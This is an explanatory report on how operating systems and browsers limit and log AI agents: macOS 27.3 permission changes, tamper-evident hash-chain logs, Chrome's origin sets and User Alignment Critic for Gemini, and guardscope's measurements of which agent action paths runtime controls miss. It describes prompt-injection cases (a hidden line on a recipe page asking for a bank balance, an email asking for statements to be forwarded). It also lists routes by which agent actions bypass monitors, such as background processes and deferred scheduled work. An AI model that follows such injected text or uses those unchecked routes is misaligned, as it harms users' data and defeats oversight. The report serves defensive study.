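**Permission.** TCC stores its decisions in a database, and System Settings displays them as a list of apps with switches. A switch shows only the current setting, so a user who finds it off in late September can't tell whether it was on two weeks earlier. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that when an app without permission tries to read a protected file, macOS refuses, records the attempt and may add the app to the list with its switch off. The list can therefore reveal refused attempts, but an app whose switch is off may instead have had permission that the user later withdrew.

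The list omits some access. macOS treats certain user actions, such as choosing a folder in an Open dialog, as consent. Tsai reports in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* that access of this kind doesn't appear in the settings and can persist until the user resets TCC and restarts the Mac. Before macOS 27, an app with Full Disk Access could also modify the user's copy of the database that records permissions. macOS 27 moved that copy to a protected location, and a post Tsai quotes in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* welcomes the move because it stops attackers with Full Disk Access from changing the user's privacy settings.

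By default, macOS does not keep a lasting record of the files each app opens. Security software can record these events through Apple's Endpoint Security framework, and an administrator can watch them with the `eslogger` command, but neither can recover events from before recording started. The general system log may contain recent decisions by TCC, the macOS permission system, though macOS discards old entries. A user who becomes suspicious after a week probably can't find out which files an agent opened.

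Meta might have better records. According to Gear Live (2026), Meta says that Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions, and any message that reached Meta's servers could have left traces there. The accounts of the dispute by Tom's Hardware, NDTV Profit and Engadget cite no entry from that trail. An entry would have helped, but it would have come from records kept by Meta, a party to the dispute.

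A switch in the "on" position shows that somebody turned it on, but not that the person knew it covered years of conversations or that an agent would search them for article ideas. Engadget reported in October that Aten "thought he had denied that permission", which could be true even if Meta's account of the software is entirely correct. Meta replied that he must have opted in, but that doesn't establish whether he understood what the setting allowed.

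Checking that the user gave permission does not establish that the person at the other end consented. The co-host, for example, never had a switch to set. Fortune (2026) reported a similar objection in August to ChatGPT's Messages plugin, whose maker says it reads messages only after a request that specifically seeks information from them. A critic, Walsh, compared this access to spyware. The messages are encrypted in transit, but another program can read them once they arrive.

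### What Apple changed in macOS 27.3

On 2 October 2026 Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It added that communication apps could also compromise the privacy of the people users write to. Apple didn't name Muse or Meta. It promised to require "very explicit user action" to grant this access in future, and said that increasingly autonomous agents made the change critical.

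Apple gave the details on 16 November with the second beta of macOS 27.3. Until then, one setting called Device Control and Data Access had let an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Apple told developers in a post that it was splitting this setting in two, as quoted by Tsai (2026) in *System & App Protection Override*. *Accessibility* is meant for assistive technology, and *System & App Protection Override* is for apps that control other apps, which includes many agents.

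Under the override, users can choose which apps an agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages. Apple warns that if they instead let the agent bypass system protections, it can control the whole Mac, see every window and capture every keystroke.

Full Disk Access now has a narrower alternative. According to Tsai, the default button when a user adds an app to the list is "Choose Folders". To grant full access instead, the user has to click a red "OK" for each type of data, click another button to turn the access on, and enter a password. Choosing folders is a clear improvement in the receipts example, because the user could select one protected folder and leave the rest closed. Its effect on Messages is less clear. According to IBTimes UK, when a code researcher found an unfinished version of folder permissions in the first beta, 9to5Mac cautioned that they might not extend to the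 folder with the message database.

These choices limit where the agent has access, but mostly not the level of access it has there. Tsai would like a read-only option, since a user may be willing to share data with an app as long as the app can't damage it. He also points out that an app can't specify to macOS which folders it needs or check which ones it was granted. The developer has to explain the choice in documentation, and the user has to make it by hand. A program therefore can't compare the access an agent requested with the access the user granted.

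Apple's post lists two further controls. Users can require an app to ask every time it needs access, and an indicator shows when one app is controlling another through the override. The indicator appears in the menu bar, and early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it even for window managers they had already approved, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Their complaint is fair, but the indicator would be a much weaker check if an agent could hide it or users routinely hid it. Viticci's *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (2026) reports a separate menu bar list of apps that have Full Disk Access.

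The change does not affect permissions that users have already given, which Apple says in its post "will remain in effect". An agent that got Full Disk Access in September therefore keeps it until its user removes it. Someone in Aten's position would have to review their existing permissions to benefit. Developers of backup and assistive apps can also request an entitlement, an authorisation from Apple, to keep using the earlier procedure for new installations.

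Viticci has some sympathy with the criticism that Apple's own assistant is exempt from this procedure. He writes that Siri AI can reach comparable data without going through the same permission flow or appearing in the Full Disk Access panel. Apple controls the operating system, so it could read the data whether or not the panel had a switch for Siri AI. Still, the panel is not a complete list of the AI systems that can read a user's files.

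As of 1 December, Apple had not released macOS 27.3 to the general public. Developers received the third beta on 30 November, according to Appleosophy's *Apple rolls out the third developer beta of iOS 27.3, and more* (2026), and public testers a day later. AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) expected the final version later in December. Details were still changing in the third beta, which removed some hidden settings that testers had used to turn off parts of the new protections, according to TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica*.

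### Would the new controls have settled the dispute?

If Aten had been using macOS 27.3, he would have had to click through a series of red buttons and type a password to give permission, which nobody is likely to do by accident. Meta's claim that he must have opted in would then be more credible, but so would his denial, because he would have been more likely to remember opting in.

They would have helped less in determining whether the agent read the messages. Apple says the menu bar indicator shows when one app controls another, and the user has to be looking at the menu bar to see it. An agent can read the Messages database through Full Disk Access without controlling another app, so the indicator would presumably stay off. A prompt at each use would warn the user at the right moment, if it applies to this kind of reading, but Apple's announcement doesn't mention a history that the user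 could consult later.

The override also opens another route to the same data. Tsai found that it doesn't appear to include Full Disk Access, but an app can reach some protected data indirectly by controlling other apps. An agent with permission to control Messages could open a conversation and read it from the screen. TCC would treat this as Messages opening its own database, much as Windows attributes the deletion of a picture to the photo program rather than to Codex.

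Apple can make a warning hard to miss, but it can't ensure that users read it. Viticci expects experienced users like himself to "happily click through" the new screens. Even a complete record of those clicks would show only that users had the information in front of them, not that they understood it.

### A log that reveals changes

A history of reads would have settled the question that Reece's test couldn't, but only if Aten and Meta could both trust it. Each could suspect the other of removing an entry. A tamper-evident log would expose a removal by either side, and the simplest kind is a *hash chain*.

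A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value, always the same one for the same data. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same value. In a hash chain, the value for each entry also depends on the value before it. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ means joining the two together. A toy version makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Give each event a number $m_i$, start with $h_0 = 0$, and keep the last two digits of $7h_{i-1} + m_i$. An imaginary log for an agent like Muse might then contain five entries.

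| Entry | Event | $m_i$ | $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User turns on Full Disk Access | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | User turns on the Messages connector | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | Agent reads the Messages database | 38 | 39 |
| 4 | Agent suggests an article | 71 | 44 |
| 5 | User turns off Full Disk Access | 26 | 34 |

For entry 3, the calculation is $7 \times 43 + 38 = 339$, which gives 39. If somebody deletes that entry to hide the reading, entry 4 follows entry 2, and a checker computes $7 \times 43 + 71 = 372$ and gets 72. The log has 44 there, so the checker can tell that something between the two entries has changed. Renumbering the entries doesn't hide the deletion, because the mismatch is in the chain values.

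A more careful attacker recalculates everything after the deletion. The suggestion gets the value 72, and the last entry becomes $7 \times 72 + 26 = 530$, or 30. Every calculation in the shortened log is now correct, so a checker who has only the log can't detect the deletion. Using SHA-256 wouldn't prevent this, because the function is public and anyone who can write to the log can run it.

The defence is to keep a copy of the latest value somewhere the attacker can't reach. If the user's phone had stored the value 34 after entry 5, that value would not match the new ending of 30. The copy also exposes an attacker who cuts entries off the end, which leaves a shorter but still valid chain. It protects only the entries made before it, so the log has to send out new values often.

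*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, 1999) describes a log for a computer that an attacker may later take over. The computer and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, $A_1$. For each entry, the computer uses the current key to compute an authentication code, then replaces the key with its hash, $A_{i+1} = H(A_i)$, and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 4 finds $A_5$ but can't reverse the hash to get $A_3$, so they can't forge a code for entry 3. The trusted machine can derive every key from $A_1$ and check the whole log. The method can't protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the computer records.

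That design suits a user who worries about an outsider breaking in, but it wouldn't settle a dispute with Meta if Meta's own software held the keys from the first entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach assume that the logger itself may be dishonest. In their scheme, independent auditors keep the short values that the logger publishes and challenge it to prove that a particular entry is still in the log, and that today's log continues the one they saw before without altering it. The auditors also have to compare values with each other, or the logger could keep a different history for each of them.

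Such checks would be slow with a simple hash chain, because proving that one entry is present can mean replaying much of the log. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead, so a proof needs only the values along one path from the entry to the top. For a log of 80 million events, they give a proof size of 3 KB for their prototype and 800 MB for a classic hash chain. With 3 KB proofs, an auditor could check a busy agent's log regularly.

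### Events that nobody recorded

All these methods protect only entries that have been written. Suppose the imaginary agent reads the database but the logger never records the read. The log then contains four events, and its correctly computed values are 14, 43, 72 and 30, the same values the careful attacker produced by deleting entry 3. This time, however, the user's phone also has 30, because the log never had a different final value. Every check passes, even though the log omits the one event Aten would want to know about.

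A log has *integrity* if nobody has changed it, and hashing can test that. It is *complete* if it contains every event it is supposed to cover. No calculation on the log can establish completeness, because that depends on where the logger sits and what can bypass it. Anderson's second requirement, that the monitor is always invoked, therefore applies to the logger too. Agents do take actions that their monitors do not capture.

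Muse's own audit trail would therefore be weak evidence of what Muse didn't do, even with a perfect hash chain. A record made by macOS at the TCC check would be better, because any direct attempt to read a protected folder has to pass that check. It would still omit an agent reading messages through the Messages window, unless macOS also recorded which app was controlling which. A mismatch between the macOS record and another, such as a record of the uploads Meta's servers received, would show that one of them was incomplete. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, since both could leave out the same event.

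### Microsoft's principle and the legal duty

Microsoft has set itself a similar standard in its principles for agents on Windows. Agents must be able to produce logs of their activities, and Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". This division of work is sensible because the agent can describe what it was doing in terms a person understands, while the operating system supplies a record that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty.

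The features Microsoft has shipped fall short of the log it described. Its support page, as updated in December 2025, states the principle but doesn't list such a log among the features that the agent setting turns on. Agent accounts, Execution Containers and Sysmon each supply part of the record. Sysmon can record the most, but it writes to the ordinary Windows event log, which an administrator can clear. A company can build part of what Microsoft described by copying those events to another machine as they happen, but most people at home won't do this.

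The EU AI Act requires automatic event logs only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring and safety components of certain regulated products. Reading private messages does not by itself put a general personal agent like Muse in that category. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

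## Chrome's limits on which sites an agent may read and act on

The account and app permissions on Windows and macOS don't control what an agent does on a website. If the user is signed in to a bank, a mail service and a grocery shop, an agent that operates the browser can reach all three, so the browser has to let the agent into the shop and keep it out of the bank.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which Google published on 8 December 2025, describes how Chrome should limit Gemini, Google's AI model, when it clicks and types on websites for the user. Google began rolling out this feature, called auto browse, in late January 2026. In the design, each task gets its own set of permitted sites, so neither the user nor a developer has to list them in advance.

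### Origins and the two sets

An *origin* is the combination of a protocol, a host name and a port. `https://grocer.example/basket` and `https://grocer.example/account` have the same origin because they differ only in the path after the host name. `https://pay.grocer.example` has a different origin because its host name is different.

Under browsers' same-origin policy, a page from one origin can't read or change a page from another, even when one displays the other inside itself in an *iframe*. An advert in an iframe, for example, can't read the article around it. An agent weakens this separation because it can read one page and type what it read into another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, point out that if an agent can do this freely, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

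Google's answer is Agent Origin Sets, two lists that Chrome keeps for each session.

- *Read-only* origins are those whose content Gemini may take in. If an iframe's origin isn't on the list, Chrome doesn't show its content to the model.
- *Read-writable* origins are those where the agent may also click and type.

Chrome's limits resemble information flow control but are coarser, because they restrict data by the site it came from, regardless of how sensitive the data is.

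### A recipe, a grocery shop and a bank

Suppose the user asks Gemini to put the ingredients for a lasagne into a basket at their usual grocer. The recipe is on one site, the grocer is another, and the user's bank happens to be open in a third tab. Let $R$ be the read-only set and $W$ the read-writable set. For this task $R$ contains the recipe site, $W$ contains the grocer, and the bank is in neither. The agent can carry data from origin $a$ to origin $b$ only if

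$$a \in R \cup W \;\wedge\; b \in W.$$

| Data from | To the recipe site | To the grocer | To the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | no | yes | no |
| Grocer | no | yes | no |
| Bank | no | no | no |

Two of the nine flows remain. The agent can copy the ingredients into the grocer's search box, which is what the user wanted, and it can move data within the grocer's site. A hidden line in the recipe might tell the agent to fetch the user's bank balance. Even if the model doesn't recognise the trick and tries to obey, it will fail because it has never received the bank's page and can't click there.

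Some of the "no" entries depend on other checks. Requesting a page sends its URL to the site that hosts it. If an agent could make up URLs, it could open `recipes.example/search?q=12+Mill+Lane` and reveal the user's home address to the recipe site without typing anything into its pages. Chrome therefore restricts model-generated URLs to known, public ones. In principle, the choice of page can still leak a little data. If the recipe site has 1,024 public pages, each visit conveys up to 10 bits, so two visits could reveal a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values. The attacker would need to control the recipe site and have a working injection, and the visits would have to pass the other checks.

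The user can also let data pass between sites without meaning to. Parker writes that the model may use any page the user explicitly shared during the session. If the user shared the bank tab to ask about a payment, data could then flow from the bank to the grocer. Chat history might have a similar effect, because Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini carried information from earlier conversations into other tabs. Parker's post doesn't cover how the origin sets treat that information.

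### How a new site gets in

The *planner* is Google's name for the model that reads pages and chooses the next action. Google assumes that a hostile page may take control of it. The planner can propose new origins but can't approve them. A separate gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. When the planner tries to open a site outside the readable set, the gating function must approve the site before Chrome starts to load it. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself.

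In the lasagne task, the grocer and the bank are easy cases, but other sites are harder. The grocer may take payments through another company's site, and the recipe may link to a site with discount coupons. If the gate blocks the payment site, the user can't finish the order. If it makes the coupon site read-writable and that site is hostile, the agent can send it anything it has read on the recipe site or at the grocer. Because the gate decides without the page's contents, a hostile site with a plausible name may be hard to tell from an honest one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Google determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input.

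### The User Alignment Critic

Google uses a second model built with Gemini, the User Alignment Critic, to check the agent's actions even on sites in the read-writable set. After the planner chooses an action and before the browser carries it out, the critic approves or vetoes it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. If the planner keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

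The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, because a model that read the page could fall for the same injection as the planner. Parker credits part of the idea to the "dual-LLM pattern", in which one model handles untrusted text and another, shielded from that text, holds the authority to act. He claims that this design prevents the web from poisoning the critic "directly". An attacker could still try to influence the critic indirectly if the metadata includes any text from the planner, which has read the page. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains.

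The isolation also prevents the critic from judging anything that depends on the page's content. For example, a fake review on a grocer's site might contain an instruction for AI agents to buy the most expensive tinned tomatoes. The planner then proposes adding a tin of tomatoes to the basket, which matches the user's request, and the critic can't trace the choice to the review because it never receives it. Legitimate actions can be just as hard to assess. If the agent adds anchovies, the critic can't check whether the recipe calls for them. Accepting the planner's choice of ingredients would let some attacks through, but vetoing unexpected ingredients would block some of the user's shopping.

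Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler. This argument is convincing for large departures from the task, such as starting a money transfer during a grocery order. For subtler departures, the critic's value depends on its recall and false positive rate. Google has published neither figure, whereas Anthropic has published error rates for the model that reviews actions in Claude Code.

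### Fixed rules and model decisions

Some of Chrome's checks are deterministic, meaning that a fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input. Others depend on a model's judgement.

| Check | What decides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive sites, such as banking and medical ones | A list | Before the agent opens the site |
| Addresses generated by the model | A rule that permits only known, public addresses | Before Chrome loads the address |
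| Relevance of a new origin | A model | Before the origin joins a set |
| User Alignment Critic | A model | Before each action |
| Detection of prompt injection | A model | On every page the agent reads |
| Pause before purchases, messages and similar actions | Mainly a model, as Parker describes it | Before the action |

If a list omits a small bank, the check misses that bank every time, but Google can fix this by adding it. A model's mistakes are harder to find and correct, and an attacker can keep rewording a page until one version gets through. Parker concedes that the injection detector "cannot flag everything" that might influence the agent.

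Checking whether a site is in an origin set is deterministic, but a model decides which sites go into the set. An attacker therefore doesn't have to defeat the check if they can get the model to add their site.

### Confirmations and the work log

Chrome also asks the user for approval before the agent opens a site on the sensitive list or signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. The model can't directly access the stored passwords. Parker writes that before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or leave the last step to the user.

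The word "try" suggests that the agent sometimes won't pause. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) goes further and says that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. He doesn't explain what changed, and neither post reports how often the agent goes ahead without asking. The prompts also work only if users pay attention to them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people didn't reliably notice warnings and frequent prompts led to less secure behaviour.

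While the agent works, Chrome lists each step in a work log in the tab, and the user can pause, take over or stop the task. Berschadski describes the log as a record of the agent's "exact logic", but neither he nor Parker explains whether Chrome compiles it from the actions carried out or the model writes it. Any reasons the model wrote would have the same weakness as Muse's explanation to Aten.

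Chrome History provides a second record. Berschadski reports that it tags pages the agent visited in the background as agent actions, which helps distinguish the agent's activity from the user's, much as a separate Windows account does. But a history entry for the grocer's basket page doesn't show what the agent put in the basket. Users can also delete their history, so it isn't tamper-evident.

### What an outsider can audit

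Parker expects the design to provide a security mechanism that "can be audited and reasoned about within the client". The client is Chrome on the user's device, and much of its code is public through Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the browser. Chromium's folder for agent code includes the component that tracks permitted origins, the safety lists, a journal of actions and tests for the gate. Chromium (2025) also publishes the code that decides whether the agent's tab may move to a new page. It works in this order:

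1. If company policy explicitly allows or blocks the address, that settles the matter.
2. Otherwise, a fixed safety list can allow or block the move.
3. If neither applies and the new page has the same origin as the current one, Chrome loads it.
4. For a different origin, Chrome consults the list of sensitive sites. If the site is on it, Chrome asks the user or blocks the page, unless the user has already confirmed that origin.
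5. If the site isn't sensitive and its origin is already on the task's permitted list, Chrome loads the page.
6. If the origin is new, Chrome asks Google's server, asks the user or simply loads the page, depending on its settings.

An auditor can establish from this code that Chrome checks the site in a tab before the agent acts there. If the tab moves to another origin during the check, Chrome cancels the action, so the agent can't use an approval for one site on another. Chrome also records each batch of actions in the journal before starting it. The journal has less information about the user's consent, because the entry for a confirmation request leaves the site's address blank.

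The server makes the relevance decision. When Chrome queries the server about a new origin, an auditor can verify that Chrome obeys a refusal, but not that the server would refuse a hostile site. Chrome also accepts some origins without a separate query, because a setting that is on by default lets a tool request from the server add an origin to the permitted list. Chrome then relies on whatever checks the server made before sending the request.

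Even with all the code, an auditor couldn't be sure which checks apply to a particular user. In one published version, Chromium's defaults turn on the gate and the prompts for sensitive sites but turn off confirmation of new origins. With these defaults, a new site that isn't on a list passes the last step without Chrome checking with the user or the server. Google can change these settings remotely through field trials, which give groups of users different values, so two people with the same version of Chrome may have different limits.

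Chrome has a setting, called "dark launch" mode in Chromium's code comments, in which it checks a new origin with the server, logs the response and loads the page anyway. Like the permissive mode in Microsoft's containers, this can show how often the check would interrupt legitimate work before Google enforces it. Google hasn't published results from this mode.

Parker's claim therefore holds for much of the enforcement, but not for the decision about which sites belong in the zone, because that decision depends on a language model.

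### What Google released and what others tested

Parker writes that Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set, because the right balance is hard to find before seeing how the limits affect real tasks. With a single set, any site the agent has to visit is presumably in it, so the recipe site would be writable too. The agent could then carry the user's address from the grocer to the recipe site, which the full design forbids. There would also be no read-only list to keep unrelated iframes from the model.

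Later evidence doesn't show whether Google has added the missing read-only list. The gate in the public code checks only a tab's main page, not its iframes. Chromium describes its origin tracker as managing the origins that Chrome has allowed for navigation and those it has asked the user about. Neither group is a read-only list, but another part of Chrome could restrict what the model reads.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome and six other browser agents in late January and early February 2026. They built a page that said "My name is Alice. I like cats." and embedded an iframe from a different domain that said she liked horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. The answers from Chrome's agent, Gemini, included horses, so it had read across origins. It read other tabs only with the user's permission.

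The researchers also gave the agents a page with instructions to fill in a form and asked them to do whatever the page instructed. Gemini refused. The researchers didn't find an injection that worked on Chrome, but they weren't trying to develop a sophisticated one. They conclude that if an injection did succeed, a hostile site could use Gemini to steal data from another origin or forge the user's actions there.

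This is good evidence about what Gemini could read but weaker evidence about Google's design, because the iframe was relevant to the question and a working read-only set might have included it. The experiments also don't measure the critic, because the researchers attribute Gemini's refusal to the model's own guardrails. In their paper, they recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In an FAQ updated in April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and place Chrome with Gemini among the more powerful and riskier products.

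Google's own updates contain no measurements. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, reports that the team was tuning the defences on real-world use and had built more sets of test attacks. In August, Berschadski described the critic and the origin limits in much the same terms as Parker, but did not say whether the read-only set was active. Google must have some figures, because Parker writes that engineers get a success rate from automated attacks on the agent after each change.

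Google also offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries. But as Anderson argued about tiger teams, failing to break into a system doesn't show that it is secure.

### Misuse within a permitted site

Even if both sets work perfectly, the agent can still move data within a single origin. The user's basket, past orders, saved addresses and product reviews can all share the grocer's origin. A malicious review could tell the agent to copy the user's home address into a public review, and the data would never cross a boundary that Chrome enforces. The access level is also coarse, because the read-writable set permits clicking, and one click may be enough to add tomatoes to the basket, cancel next week's delivery or close the account.

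Webmail is even harder to protect, because the agent has to read and write on the mail site to answer a message from a friend. Suppose another email tells it to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. If the agent complies, it stays on a site Chrome permits, and the mail service delivers the statements to the attacker. Parker writes that Google's automated attacks prioritize user-generated content and adverts, so Google evidently expects hostile text on otherwise legitimate sites.

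To stop such an attack, Chrome has to rely on the injection detector, the critic and the confirmation before sending. The critic has a reasonable chance of catching it if the user asked for one reply and the agent tries to forward something else, but it has much less to compare the action with if the user asked Gemini to "deal with my inbox". The confirmation can still prevent the leak if the agent pauses and the user notices the unfamiliar recipient.

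Berschadski describes rules that companies can add in Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid product, to inspect what agents transfer and block sensitive material such as financial data. Such a rule could stop an agent from transferring a bank statement even on a permitted site, though he gives no figures for how much the rules catch.

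## How many of an agent's actions the checks see: the guardscope measurements

Every page that Chrome's agent opens must pass through the browser, so Google has an obvious place for its checks. An agent that can run commands has many more ways to act on a computer, and a check covers only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed. Anderson's second requirement was that a monitor is always invoked. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how far current products meet this requirement. They write that nobody had previously compared the actions a product checks with those the kernel observed.

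*Metis* (2026), which describes another system for controlling agents, holds that a checkpoint must report which paths it covers.

### Fifteen routes from a decision to an effect

An *action path* is a route by which a model's decision takes effect. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 of them in nine families. Several involve a *tool server*, a program that offers tools to agents, often through MCP.

| Family | Paths | What happens |
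|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | 2 | A tool works only in the harness's memory, or the harness's own code opens a file or connection |
| Started processes | 2 | The harness starts a program that ends with the tool call, or one that keeps running afterwards |
| Network | 2 | Code connects to a server directly, or goes through a helper program on the same machine |
| Remote tool server | 1 | The harness sends a tool request over HTTP |
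| Local tool server | 2 | The harness sends the request through a child program's input and output, or another local channel |
| Nested call | 1 | One tool calls another tool server |
| Delegation | 1 | The agent passes work to a sub-agent |
| Deferred work | 1 | The agent leaves a task with a scheduler or system service |
| Outside tool calls | 3 | The harness acts on model output that contains no tool call, asks a tool server for something other than a tool, or receives a request from the server |

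Two paths can start from the same command. If the agent runs a script that adds up the receipts and exits, approving the command covers all of the script's work. But if the script stays in the background and processes new receipts next week, nobody approves those later operations, so Toyoda and colleagues count this as a separate path.

The researchers drew up the list by studying real harnesses and debating candidates with two AI models, and they don't prove that it is complete. None of the 15 descriptions mentions an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard, which is an obvious omission for a user's own device. When Codex clicks "Delete" in a photo program, the closest match is the path through a helper program, since a program other than the agent deletes the picture.

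### Eight places for a check

Toyoda and colleagues use the term *runtime control* for a product that checks an agent while it works. They work out what would happen on each path under eight arrangements, including one with no runtime control. There are three main outcomes.

- *Checked*: the path crosses a point where the control makes a decision.
- *Prevented*: something outside the control's policy blocks the action. The firewall rule for Codex's offline account on Windows would count.
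- *Bypassed*: the action crosses neither and takes effect without any decision.

They mark a result as *conditional* if it depends on the particular installation. Counting the paths under each heading gives the following totals.

| Placement | Checked | Conditional | Prevented | Information the check can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | 3 | 0 | Full text of each request |
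| Same gateway, direct network access blocked | 1 | 4 | 1 | Full text of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | 3 | 4 | 1 | Full text of each request |
| The harness's permission system | 5 | 1 | 0 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Permission system plus HTTP gateway | 5 | 1 | 0 | Tool name, arguments, session, full request |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | 1 | 0 | Argument values |
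| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 1 | 0 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

A gateway sits between the harness and its tool servers. In its simplest form, it handles only HTTP requests, so it checks one of the 15 paths. The harness's permission system checks five of them, because it also covers subprocesses, local tool servers and tools that work purely in memory.

A control in the kernel could check 13 paths in any installation. It can't check a tool that works purely in the harness's memory, because such a tool makes no requests to the operating system. It can check deferred work only if that work, when it eventually runs, reaches one of the control's *hooks*, the points in the kernel where it can observe or intervene.

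Five paths escape every placement below the kernel:

- operations that the harness's own code performs directly
- requests that go through a local helper program
- work left with a scheduler
- programs that outlive their tool call
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

The number five depends partly on classification. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as an example of direct operations. But Li and colleagues found access checks inside individual tools in Claude Code, so its harness does control at least some of these operations.

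Toyoda and colleagues also conclude that combining controls below the kernel adds information but no coverage. This is true of the five paths but too strong as a general rule. In their table, an HTTP gateway alone might check a tool that calls another tool server, but they mark that path as bypassed when the harness's permission system is added. This looks like a mistake, because adding a second check shouldn't disable the first.

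Most of the surveyed products run at positions where they see fewer of an agent's actions, and gateways are the largest group. A kernel control is harder to deploy because it has to run on the same machine as the agent.

### Replaying 15 actions

To test the derived results, the researchers built each arrangement and ran a fixed set of 15 actions through it. Seven are tool calls, sent over HTTP or to a local child program. The other eight write files, start processes, use the network directly or access credentials. Together the actions exercise only four of the 15 paths.

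Each test has four steps.

1. guardscope starts the harness and the control, then issues one action that the policy has to refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would appear to miss everything.
2. guardscope feeds the 15 actions to the harness in place of a model's output. No live model takes part, so every placement faces the same actions.
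3. The control records each decision it makes. Meanwhile a separate sensor, Tracee, records events in the kernel. Tracee uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs inside the kernel.
4. guardscope compares the two records and treats the control's own record as a claim. If the kernel sensor recorded an action and the control made no decision about it, the action counts as bypassed, and a refusal counts only if the sensor confirms that the action had no effect.

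The runs gave these results:

| Control | The 7 tool calls | The 8 other actions |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP gateway | Checked over HTTP only | All bypassed |
| HTTP gateway, direct network access blocked | Checked over HTTP only | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network access blocked | All checked | 2 prevented, 6 bypassed |
| Permission system, with or without a gateway | All checked | All bypassed |
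| Policy engine inside the agent's process | All checked | All bypassed |
| ActPlane, in the kernel | All bypassed | 7 checked, 1 bypassed |

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced ActPlane, which applies rules to events such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection. In the guardscope test, it checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one by killing a process as it started. It missed all the tool calls and one network message of a kind its hooks don't cover.

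Toyoda and colleagues write that the runs confirmed their derived results for the actions they tested, including those at the kernel. That is generous, because their table marks both tool-call paths as checked from the kernel, yet all seven tool calls in the test bypassed the check. The 13 paths are an upper limit on what a kernel check could cover, while the test measured one existing product, which also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions.

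The harness's permission system and ActPlane each checked seven of the 15 actions, or 47%, with no overlap. Running both should therefore cover 14, though nobody tested the combination. The percentages mean little because the researchers chose the mix of actions. More tool calls would have raised the harness's percentage, and more file writes would have raised ActPlane's.

The researchers compared two harnesses in only one arrangement, the simplest gateway, and the results were the same with both. The results for the other 11 paths, including every conditional result, come from their analysis alone.

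Guardscope counts an action as checked even when the control makes the wrong decision about it, such as when a badly written rule lets a harmful action through. ActPlane's developers did test decisions, using 190 coding runs that an AI agent had prepared, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three controls that examine tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Those three handled almost none of the cases in which a harmless-looking command produced the forbidden effect, so coverage explains much of the difference.

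However, ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 acceptable runs, a false positive rate of 24%. The other three controls wrongly interfered with 24 to 28 runs. Seventeen of ActPlane's 18 errors happened because a model had translated the written instructions into a rule that was too broad.

### Wide coverage with little context

A kernel sensor has the widest coverage but the least information about what an action means. Suppose the agent asks a tool server to read `Documents/bank-login.txt`. A gateway receives the tool's name and the file's path, and can compare them with the user's request about receipts. A kernel sensor records that a certain process opened the file. It doesn't record the task or tool call that led to the event, and the user's own programs produce similar events at the same time.

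A kernel sensor may also record an action without recording the part that matters. A tool request over the network reaches the kernel as data for an open connection, and Toyoda and colleagues' sensor doesn't capture the contents of that data. The sensor can record that the agent contacted the mail server, but not that the agent asked the server to delete a message.

A gateway or permission system can approve the right command and still allow the wrong one to run, because the request may change before it reaches the program that executes it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) explains that a call passes through several layers of software, each of which may alter it. The agent's transcript contains the call and its result, but not what each layer received, so developers may blame the model for a change that the software made.

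### Joining the model's words to system events

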